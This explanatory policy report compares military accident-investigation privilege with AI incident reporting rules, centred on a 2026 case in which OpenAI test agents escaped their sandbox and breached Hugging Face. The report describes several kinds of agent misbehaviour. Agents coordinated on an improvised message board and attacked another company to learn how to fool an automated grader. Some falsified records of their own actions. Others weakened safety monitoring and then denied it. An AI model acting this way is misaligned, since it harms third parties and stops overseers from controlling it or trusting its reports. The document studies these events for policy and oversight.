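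In April 2020, a Canadian Cyclone helicopter crashed into the sea off Greece while returning to its ship, killing all six people on board. In a published report, investigators traced the crash to the flight control software. When a pilot made large manual inputs while an automatic flight mode was still on, the software could counteract them, and the crew had no warning of this. The public learned about a dangerous design from the report, which quoted no confidential interviews.

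Both military rules and statute protect Canadian witnesses. Parliament amended the Aeronautics Act in 2014 to cover military investigations that involve civilians, and gave legal protection to the statements investigators collect. An engineer at a helicopter manufacturer therefore has more secure protection in Canada than in the United States, where protection depends on judges continuing to accept *Machin*.

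#### The Netherlands

The Dutch Safety Board is a civilian body that can investigate the armed forces as well as airlines, factories and hospitals. On July 6, 2016, a mortar shell exploded during a training exercise in Mali, killing two Dutch soldiers and badly injuring a third. The board's report, published in September 2017, found that the defense ministry had bought the shells in a hurry for an earlier mission in Afghanistan and skipped some of its own safety checks, partly because it assumed the US military had done them. Heat and moisture could make the shells unstable. The board also criticized the medical care available to the Dutch troops at the base.

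The defense minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, resigned within a week, and the chief of defense stepped down too. Parliament could hold the minister responsible based on the board's findings, but soldiers who had spoken to the board were still protected, because the law that created it prevents courts and disciplinary bodies from using its report or its witnesses' statements as evidence.

### Is secrecy the price of candor?

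Britain, Canada and the Netherlands show that safety investigators can publish their findings and still protect what witnesses tell them. Nobody has compared what British, Canadian and American mechanics tell investigators after similar crashes, and a British witness may well hold back something that an American would say in confidence. But investigators in all three countries went well beyond describing the wreckage and found embarrassing failures in their own countries' forces. If publication does make witnesses less frank, it hasn't stopped investigators from finding causes like these.

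The US services have a better argument when there is only one witness. Suppose only the F-15 mechanic knows that his flashlight was failing. If the safety board publishes a finding that poor light caused the mistake, his colleagues will know who said so even though his statement is secret. A rule against using the finding in court or for discipline would still protect his job and his freedom, but the pilot's widow could blame him, and a supervisor who had issued the flashlight could hold a grudge.

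This problem affects recommendations less than findings. A recommendation such as "Redesign the rods so that they fit only one way" reveals nothing about the mechanic, the flashlight or the supervisor. The Air Force could publish its safety boards' recommendations, and the progress made on each, while rarely exposing a witness. It would sometimes have to withhold a recommendation that revealed a military weakness, such as a fault an enemy could exploit before it was repaired. After the errors of 1986 and 1991, a public list showing that the rods had still not been redesigned would have warned the mechanics at Spangdahlem and given Major Lowry's family a reason to ask why nobody had acted.

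## How were the AI test incidents of 2026 disclosed?

OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers in July 2026. OpenAI investigated itself, without an accident board. It invited three outside researchers to examine part of what had happened, and it decided what to publish. It announced the breach one day after realizing its own models were responsible and published a technical report five weeks later, but some of its staff had seen warning signs as early as May.

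### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do without them, and relied on an isolated environment, or "sandbox", to keep them off the internet. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run commands and use tools without a person directing each step. They found a flaw in the service that supplied them with software and used it to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, with the help of login credentials that other people had left exposed online.

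Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26. The date Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left one another messages on an improvised message board and reached the internet without permission. | An OpenAI team that saw some of this |
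| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity during an ExploitGym run. | On-call staff, who advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that the internal software service had been compromised at administrator level. | Responders, who took the service offline |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. | Hugging Face, which cut off their access on July 13 |
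| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. | The public, but not whose agent it was |
| July 20 | OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face. | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its role. | The public |

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no link to Hugging Face. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

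In its July 21 announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. California later alleged in a lawsuit that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it (Stanciuc, 2026). Judging by the dates in the technical report, both accounts are incomplete. OpenAI's staff found the credentials themselves but needed Hugging Face to confirm what they had found, and Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion a week earlier.

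### Slow to notice or slow to tell?

A promise of confidentiality can persuade people to describe what they know, but it can't help if nobody has noticed anything. Whether it could have shortened this delay therefore depends on whether people were withholding what they knew or hadn't yet noticed the problem.

From July 11 to July 20, the main problem was detection. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and no legal protection would have changed that. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it learned of the incident and told the public the next day.

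The speed of OpenAI's disclosure is weak evidence of candor, though. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its evidence included the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could not have hidden its role for long. OpenAI was like a mechanic who is almost certain to be caught and is better off reporting his mistake even without protection.

The weeks before the breach are harder to classify because people at OpenAI did notice some of the agents' activity. On June 27, responders found that agents were using the software service as a message board and to move through the network. Yet when OpenAI investigated the July 5 compromise, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, but by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages.

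Nothing in the technical report suggests that anyone hid the June 27 alert. The staff who saw it seem to have thought it didn't matter much, like the hospital staff who didn't think harm to a patient was worth reporting. A rule requiring staff to report any unauthorized communication between agents to a senior person would probably have helped more here than a promise of confidentiality.

OpenAI did follow such a custom for software flaws. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately to the product's maker before publishing it, and on July 6 OpenAI reported the flaw in the software service to its developer, JFrog. OpenAI took longer to tell outsiders how its models had behaved. Neither its July 21 announcement nor the updates it added a week later mentioned the messages in May, the alert on June 27 or the compromise on July 5. OpenAI employees described the May activity at the Black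 Hat security conference on August 5, and the technical report covered the June 27 alert three weeks later.

This may have been reluctance, or OpenAI may still have been working out what happened, since it had called its July findings preliminary. It did have a reason to hesitate, because admitting mistakes could bring bad press. The technical report acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and the same day the news site Axios published *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

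### What the outside investigators could see

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a separate report on August 26. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist had spent six days at OpenAI.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation. On July 29, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents had done and why. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any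 nonpublic information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators marked some removals and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. One of the marked removals concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited them back twice. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million message board entries, and had talked to nine OpenAI researchers. The extra material led them to substantially expand and revise the report. Unlike an Air Force safety board, they had to ask for their evidence and could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

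OpenAI announced in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get test solutions, and Fortune (2026) reported the same motive on July 29. But Wijk and colleagues later found that within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any of their tasks. The agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to check how they had got their answers, and they had no way to make the answers look honestly earned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

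The correction affects what other developers need to protect. A company that thinks its agents are looking for the answers will secure the answers, but if agents are trying to fool the grader, it also needs to protect the grading software and the logs. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30 to 40 percent of its target programs. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still said the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. The outside team had not seen that report before publication.

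Several things remained unsettled:

- The agreement excluded the question of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, as well as how the behavior had arisen in training.
- The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions as experiments. The team found no case in which an agent had successfully altered the record afterwards, but could not rule it out.
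- The transcripts were so long that the team had to rely on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not exclude the possibility that it had misled them.

The falsified records weaken one assumption behind borrowing the military model, that investigators will have reliable evidence to check accounts against. Air Force investigators can usually check a mechanic's story against the flight recorder and the wreckage, but investigators of an AI incident may have to check logs against other logs and what engineers remember.

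Engineers' memories also matter because neither report explained why the staff on duty on June 27 let the evaluation continue. The outside team had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how it had conducted its own investigation. OpenAI wrote one sentence about the decision and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Perhaps the staff had seen many similar alerts that came to nothing, or perhaps stopping the run would have wasted days of work and nobody wanted to be the one to order it. The logs are unlikely to show the reason, but somebody might explain it more freely in confidence.

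Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. The report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July, which included lines of code. The outside investigators partly described the instructions, reporting that OpenAI had told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned it that any other approach would fail the test.

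### Cases that outsiders might never have found

Hugging Face noticed that it was under attack. An event that the target has overlooked is a better test of a company's willingness to disclose.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

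The interval was between two and four months, but that doesn't by itself show that OpenAI was reluctant to disclose the breach. After the Hugging Face breach, the company searched the records of millions of past training and test runs for similar behavior. In its July 28 update, it reported finding a few more cases in which models had used exposed credentials on other services, and promised to keep notifying the owners. If the search turned up the Medicare breach only in September, the delay came from poor detection. If OpenAI already knew about it in July, Australia waited weeks while someone decided what to say, the kind of delay that legal protection might shorten.

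Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications in October is a more encouraging example. The State Department might well have assumed that a confused applicant had sent the forms, so Anthropic could probably have said nothing. But the event was harmless and faintly comic, so disclosing it hurt the company less than admitting to a break-in would have.

OpenAI also published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. Fortune counted 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June, so the public typically learned of them months after they happened. Later that month, ABC News reported on two more recent cases that OpenAI had described, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but acknowledged it had no satisfying explanation.

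Publishing a case before anyone can explain it is useful because another company may recognize the behavior. But the series is only a selection. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. According to Stanciuc, it told California's attorney general soon afterward that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The two counts may use different definitions, and OpenAI may have left out dozens of near-identical or trivial events. Readers could not have worked out from the 19 cases how common such events were, just as the number of reports to NASA doesn't show how often pilots make mistakes.

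### From disclosure to lawsuit

State officials began using the companies' publications within weeks. In August, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI and defined the breach as the events described in two web posts, OpenAI's July announcement and Hugging Face's technical account (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Fifteen states jointly demanded more openness from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened a formal investigation in August and served its own subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California's AI law had not required OpenAI to report the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

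On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He accused the company of creating a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. He asked the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates, give up profits from the practices at issue, and pay a fine of $2,500 per violation.

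California's complaint against OpenAI draws on what the company had published. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding a month later that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. This allegation closely resembles a July 19 episode that OpenAI had described in its technical report.

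A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings helps plaintiffs. But Bonta also complained that OpenAI had told the public too little. His office said the company had answered the September subpoena mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents, and he argued that its lack of transparency hid the extent of the danger. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports as proof of its openness. If OpenAI had published less, the state would have had less to quote in its complaint, but the accusation of secrecy would have been stronger.

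Under a military-style privilege, California could still have brought this lawsuit using OpenAI's logs and Hugging Face's account of the attack. But the privilege would have protected OpenAI's analysis of its own mistakes, including the admission about early signals. That would have hurt California's case, because a claim that OpenAI misled the public depends partly on what the company knew when it made its safety promises.

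OpenAI already has a kind of confidential channel. After the breach, it hired outside lawyers, along with the security company CrowdStrike and other experts to assist them. American companies often investigate this way because it lets them argue that the experts' work is privileged, meaning that opponents in court may not see it. The employee who let the June 27 run continue may have explained her reasons to the lawyers in detail. But the lawyers' job is to defend OpenAI, and if OpenAI shared her account with another AI developer so that the developer's staff could learn from it, OpenAI could lose the right to keep the account out of court.

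## What do current AI reporting rules require and protect?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no US federal law clearly required the company to report it, according to Fischer and Presta. California's reporting law covered only a narrow set of events. The European Union's was broader, and OpenAI did notify the authorities there. Since then, federal officials have warned AI companies not to stay silent, and have reportedly advised agencies to be more lenient with those that come forward. Denmark gave its pilots and controllers both a legal duty to report and a legal promise about how the authorities could use what they said, but AI companies don't have that combination.

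### Which events count

Three US states have passed reporting laws for "frontier" developers, which build the most powerful models. The EU's AI Act sets a general reporting duty, and a voluntary code of practice explains how a company can meet it.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from the start of 2027 | The duty has applied since August 2025 |
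| What triggers a report | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or catastrophic harm | Essentially the same definition | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Near misses | Only if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe | Essentially the same | Not by themselves |
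| Tests before release | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Essentially the same | Less certain if the model is not on the EU market |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code sets 2 to 15 days |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State officials | The European Commission's AI Office |

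SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gets unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such deception.

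The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Their answer fits the definition, since the breach didn't injure anyone and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

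The definition's item on deception comes closest to covering what the agents did. Some of them had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions, and many were trying to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception might not have applied. But for the item to apply, somebody would still have had to show that this behavior materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't depend on this definition.

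If the same definition had applied to the F-15s at Spangdahlem, the Air Force would have had to report the crash that killed Major Lowry, but not the crossed rods that mechanics noticed in 1986 and 1991. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' threshold. Those breakouts include a test in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies. Google confirmed the incident nearly two months later, when a newspaper asked.

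### Should the law cover near misses?

GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The public has learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, companies that were attacked and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, takes the opposite view. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the breach, argues that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses. A broad legal duty could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and companies might share less with each other if doing so could oblige them to report to the government.

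The Forum's members would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in keeping the duty narrow, but the concern about volume is reasonable. OpenAI found its cases by searching the records of millions of training and test runs, and a vague definition could require it to report thousands of harmless oddities. Aviation regulators deal with this by listing the types of event that people must report. A similar list for AI could include an agent reaching the internet without permission, or agents communicating through a channel that nobody gave them. Both happened at OpenAI in May, and a duty to report them would have given the government a warning weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

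### Why the breach was reportable in Europe

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in at a website for sharing AI models doesn't obviously fit any of these.

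The argument for reporting it depends on how the Commission and the code of practice interpret the Act. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The code, which OpenAI signed, also covers serious breaches that a model helps to cause, including cyberattacks. A company that follows the code must file its first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI learned this on July 20, so its deadline would have been July 25. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death.

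*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because the Commission's interpretation is not binding. The Act is also harder to apply to a model that exists only inside a laboratory, because it regulates models that companies place on the EU market. A developer that wanted to avoid reporting a test incident could use either argument.

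OpenAI reported anyway, but the AI Office judged the company's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Other companies could conclude that they should report more fully, or that reporting attracts investigators. The EU rules also don't require an independent investigation of the incident or require developers to share what they learn with each other. If Hugging Face had not published its own account, another company running a similar test might not have known about the danger.

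### A deadline starts when somebody notices

New York's reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, makes a difference only after the developer knows what happened. Hoefer describes another incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which a model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the incident in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even a report made immediately after detection would have reached them about two months after the tip.

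The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies facing a short deadline will file unreliable reports if they have to explain the cause of an incident before they have found it. The code of practice deals with this by separating the first report from later ones. After the first report, a company updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

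OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, the kind of delay this arrangement is meant to prevent. It later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its own investigation.

### Dangerous abilities that have not caused an incident

The incident rules don't cover a dangerous test result, such as a tester's finding that a model can write a computer worm, because nothing has gone wrong. Other parts of the same laws may apply.

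SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send California's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the EU code, companies give the AI Office a fuller report on a model's risks and test results by the time they put the model on the market.

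These duties come closer than the incident rules to covering the worm. But other developers may learn very little from a summary, even if it is true. It might mention the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" but omit how the tester discovered them, or that an earlier test had missed them.

### Who can read a report, and who can use it

SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk from the state's public records law. The emergency office can still share incident reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. From 2027, it must publish an annual summary of the incidents that combines and anonymizes the information.

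The exemption makes the report confidential but not privileged. A journalist can't get it through a records request, but the exemption does not stop the attorney general from using its contents or a plaintiff from requesting OpenAI's copy during a lawsuit.

SB 53 bars a developer from firing or otherwise retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they disclose a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to authorities such as the attorney general. The company itself gets no comparable protection. This is the opposite of the position of many military witnesses, who can obtain a promise about how their statements will be used but still fear their own commanders.

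In Europe, the AI Office must keep trade secrets and other confidential information secret. But it also enforces the AI Act, under which the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That power took effect on August 2, 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. A developer that sends the AI Office a candid report is therefore reporting to its enforcer, like a pilot who reports a mistake to the Federal Aviation Administration instead of NASA.

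The penalties also affect a company's decision to report. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. A company that expected an honest report to cost it far more in lawsuits might prefer to risk the fine. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its revenue, or €300 million for a company with revenue of €10 billion, so failing to report there is a bigger financial risk.

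GovAI recommends that policymakers test safe harbors, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious events and rules on which records developers must preserve. These measures would protect the report without relying on it as the only evidence.

### What the federal guidance asks companies to record

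On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published the broadest set of practices so far, the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). gHale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that the guidance is aimed especially at models that companies have not yet released and those with reduced safeguards, the conditions in which OpenAI was testing.

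The guidance defines a control incident by what the agent does without instruction, while the state laws focus mostly on the resulting harm. The guidance also covers near-misses, which the state laws largely omit.

Under these definitions, the agents' improvised message board probably already qualified as a control incident weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The guidance advises developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and the agents had created their own. The message board was at least a near-miss, but no state law required OpenAI to report it.

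A control incident also differs from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, and it might do so without hacking anything, for example by moving machinery without authorization or making a payment that nobody approved.

The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Before an incident, a company should decide how to score severity, rehearse its response, and set up a way for outsiders to report that its agents have affected them. Hoefer lists the records that the agencies want afterward:

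- preserved evidence, including logs that are hard to tamper with
- a reconstruction of what the agents did
- an analysis of the root cause
- an after-action report on the response

Companies should then strengthen their controls before restarting the agents, notify the government, coordinate with anyone affected and share information publicly. The guidance provides channels for reporting incidents and near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

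Tamper-resistant logs would help with one problem at OpenAI, where outside investigators could not rule out that agents had altered the record. The after-action report carries more legal risk because it would record what engineers knew and when. The Air Force would put much of this material in the privileged part of a safety report. Voluntary guidance cannot create a privilege, so a company that follows it carefully may produce better evidence against itself than one that ignores it.

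The agencies may still refine their advice. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, and listed collecting evidence and sharing incident information among the subjects for future work.

Companies also need to trust whoever receives their reports. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that officials at the NIST center that helped write the guidance had been asked to report informally to a White House office, though the center is supposed to be independent. An AI developer might worry that what it tells technical experts will reach political officials, much as pilots once distrusted the Federal Aviation Administration.

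### From a warning to a promise of leniency

President Trump formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force at the end of September 2026, after a series of break-ins by AI agents. He and leading AI companies also signed an accord that endorsed outside audits and safety precautions. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding."

In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report such incidents and remedy them immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*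 (Aydogan, 2026).

Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the leaders' warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting on October 15. They gave the job of building a reporting system to Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary whose department also uses the companies' AI. The task force has 120 days from that meeting, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI.

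Four weeks later, the approach seemed to change. Journalists gave two different accounts of the meeting on November 12:

| | Bloomberg's account | Reuters' account |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An unnamed administration official | A statement from an administration spokesperson |
| Who would benefit | AI companies that report critical incidents | Providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, that report vulnerabilities and attacks |
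| What happened | Task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer | Members discussed ways to encourage reporting without fear of legal consequences |

Bloomberg's version appears in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), and Reuters' version appears in *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Both could be accurate, since the task force may have discussed several groups of companies. But a bank that reports an attack by someone else's AI is a victim, while a developer that reports its own agent may be at fault, so a policy that protects the bank would do little for the developer's engineer.

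Nobody has published a text that a company could rely on. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes the Reuters account as a discussion of possible approaches, not a new rule or legal protection. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration publishes its conditions for waiving a pilot's penalty, and Richard Boeta could take the agency to court when it refused to waive his. An AI company that reported an incident based on an unnamed official's remarks in November would have a much weaker case.

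Even a formal version would not stop state officials or private plaintiffs from suing a company that a federal agency had declined to punish. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting. The reported advice is also closer to immunity than to privilege, because it would reduce the penalty for the incident without restricting who could quote the report.

The policy's 12-month limit creates another problem. A company that reports an incident in month eleven needs to know whether an agency could act on the report in month thirteen. If it could, companies have a reason to report early in the 12 months or wait for an extension. When the Air Force promises a mechanic that his statement will be confidential, the promise has no such end date.

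On December 3, leaders of the task force agreed with AI executives on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Auditors might find incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet about, though the accord remains nonbinding.

### The cybersecurity law that keeps expiring

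The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives AI companies some legal protection. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and with the federal government. An indicator might describe a software vulnerability or a method of attack.

The Act protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself. Indicators shared with the federal government are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and sharing them does not waive any existing legal privilege. Governments generally may not use them to regulate a company's lawful activities. For technical warnings, these protections are closer to the military safety privilege than anything in the AI reporting laws.

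If OpenAI tells other developers that agents can escape through a particular flaw in a software service, the Act probably covers that warning, which is the kind of information companies already had the least reason to hide. It probably doesn't cover an engineer's explanation that staff saw an alert on June 27 and let the test continue, because that describes a human decision. The Act also doesn't protect OpenAI from being sued over the attack on Hugging Face.

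The protection is also hard to rely on because Congress has let the law lapse several times in the past two years and, in September 2026, extended it only until December 11. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. According to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

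On December 8, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill that would fund the government through March 19 and extend the law (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Information that companies share while the law is in force remains protected even if the law later lapses. But a company that discovers a flaw during a lapse has to choose between warning others without protection and waiting for Congress to renew the law.

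### What companies share among themselves

Six companies share information through the Frontier Model Forum: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that covers three subjects:

- vulnerabilities and other flaws, such as ways to bypass a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, conduct cyberattacks or act autonomously

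The last subject covers dangerous test results that have not led to an incident. A company that receives such a result may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, including improving its own tests, safeguards and incident response. This limit resembles the military rule that investigators may use a witness's statement only to prevent mishaps. But the companies set their rule by contract, and a contract does not stop a court from ordering one of them to produce a document.

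The Frontier Model Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't describe them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies exchanged embarrassing results or mostly information about outside attackers. The agreement did not prevent the breach of Hugging Face, which isn't among the six members. The Forum also acknowledges that companies share less when they fear regulators, competitors or lawsuits.

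A newer proposal would include more organizations. In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), companies would confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. SAFE would make sure affected organizations were told promptly, analyze what went wrong, and publish advice and reusable tests. The contributors include Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that the alliance has more than 120 organizations.

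The draft calls for independent governance so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. That could be difficult. Hugging Face was the victim of the most prominent incident, and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to help investigate it. Hugging Face's and CrowdStrike's experience would be valuable, but neither company would be a neutral judge of that case.

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's aviation reporting system as a precedent for SAFE, but NASA's system depends on the Federal Aviation Administration's agreement not to seek pilots' reports. SAFE has no such agreement with a regulator, and its draft leaves companies' existing legal duties in place. SAFE could promise to remove an engineer's name and keep her account from competitors, but that promise would not give it a legal right to refuse if California subpoenaed the account.

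## How would a two-track system for AI companies work?

An AI engineer needs a promise of confidentiality that courts will honor, from someone other than her employer, before she explains why a test went wrong. The public needs a separate way to hold the company responsible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and found that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability. A company that expects a fine won't volunteer much to the agency that imposes it. Both goals may therefore require separate systems, which the armed forces already have.

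### What researchers have proposed

GovAI recommends a wider reporting duty, trials of safe harbors, and better ways of tracing an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, and four days later OpenAI worked out whose agent it was. Developers would have to plan repairs, and somebody would check that the repairs were made.

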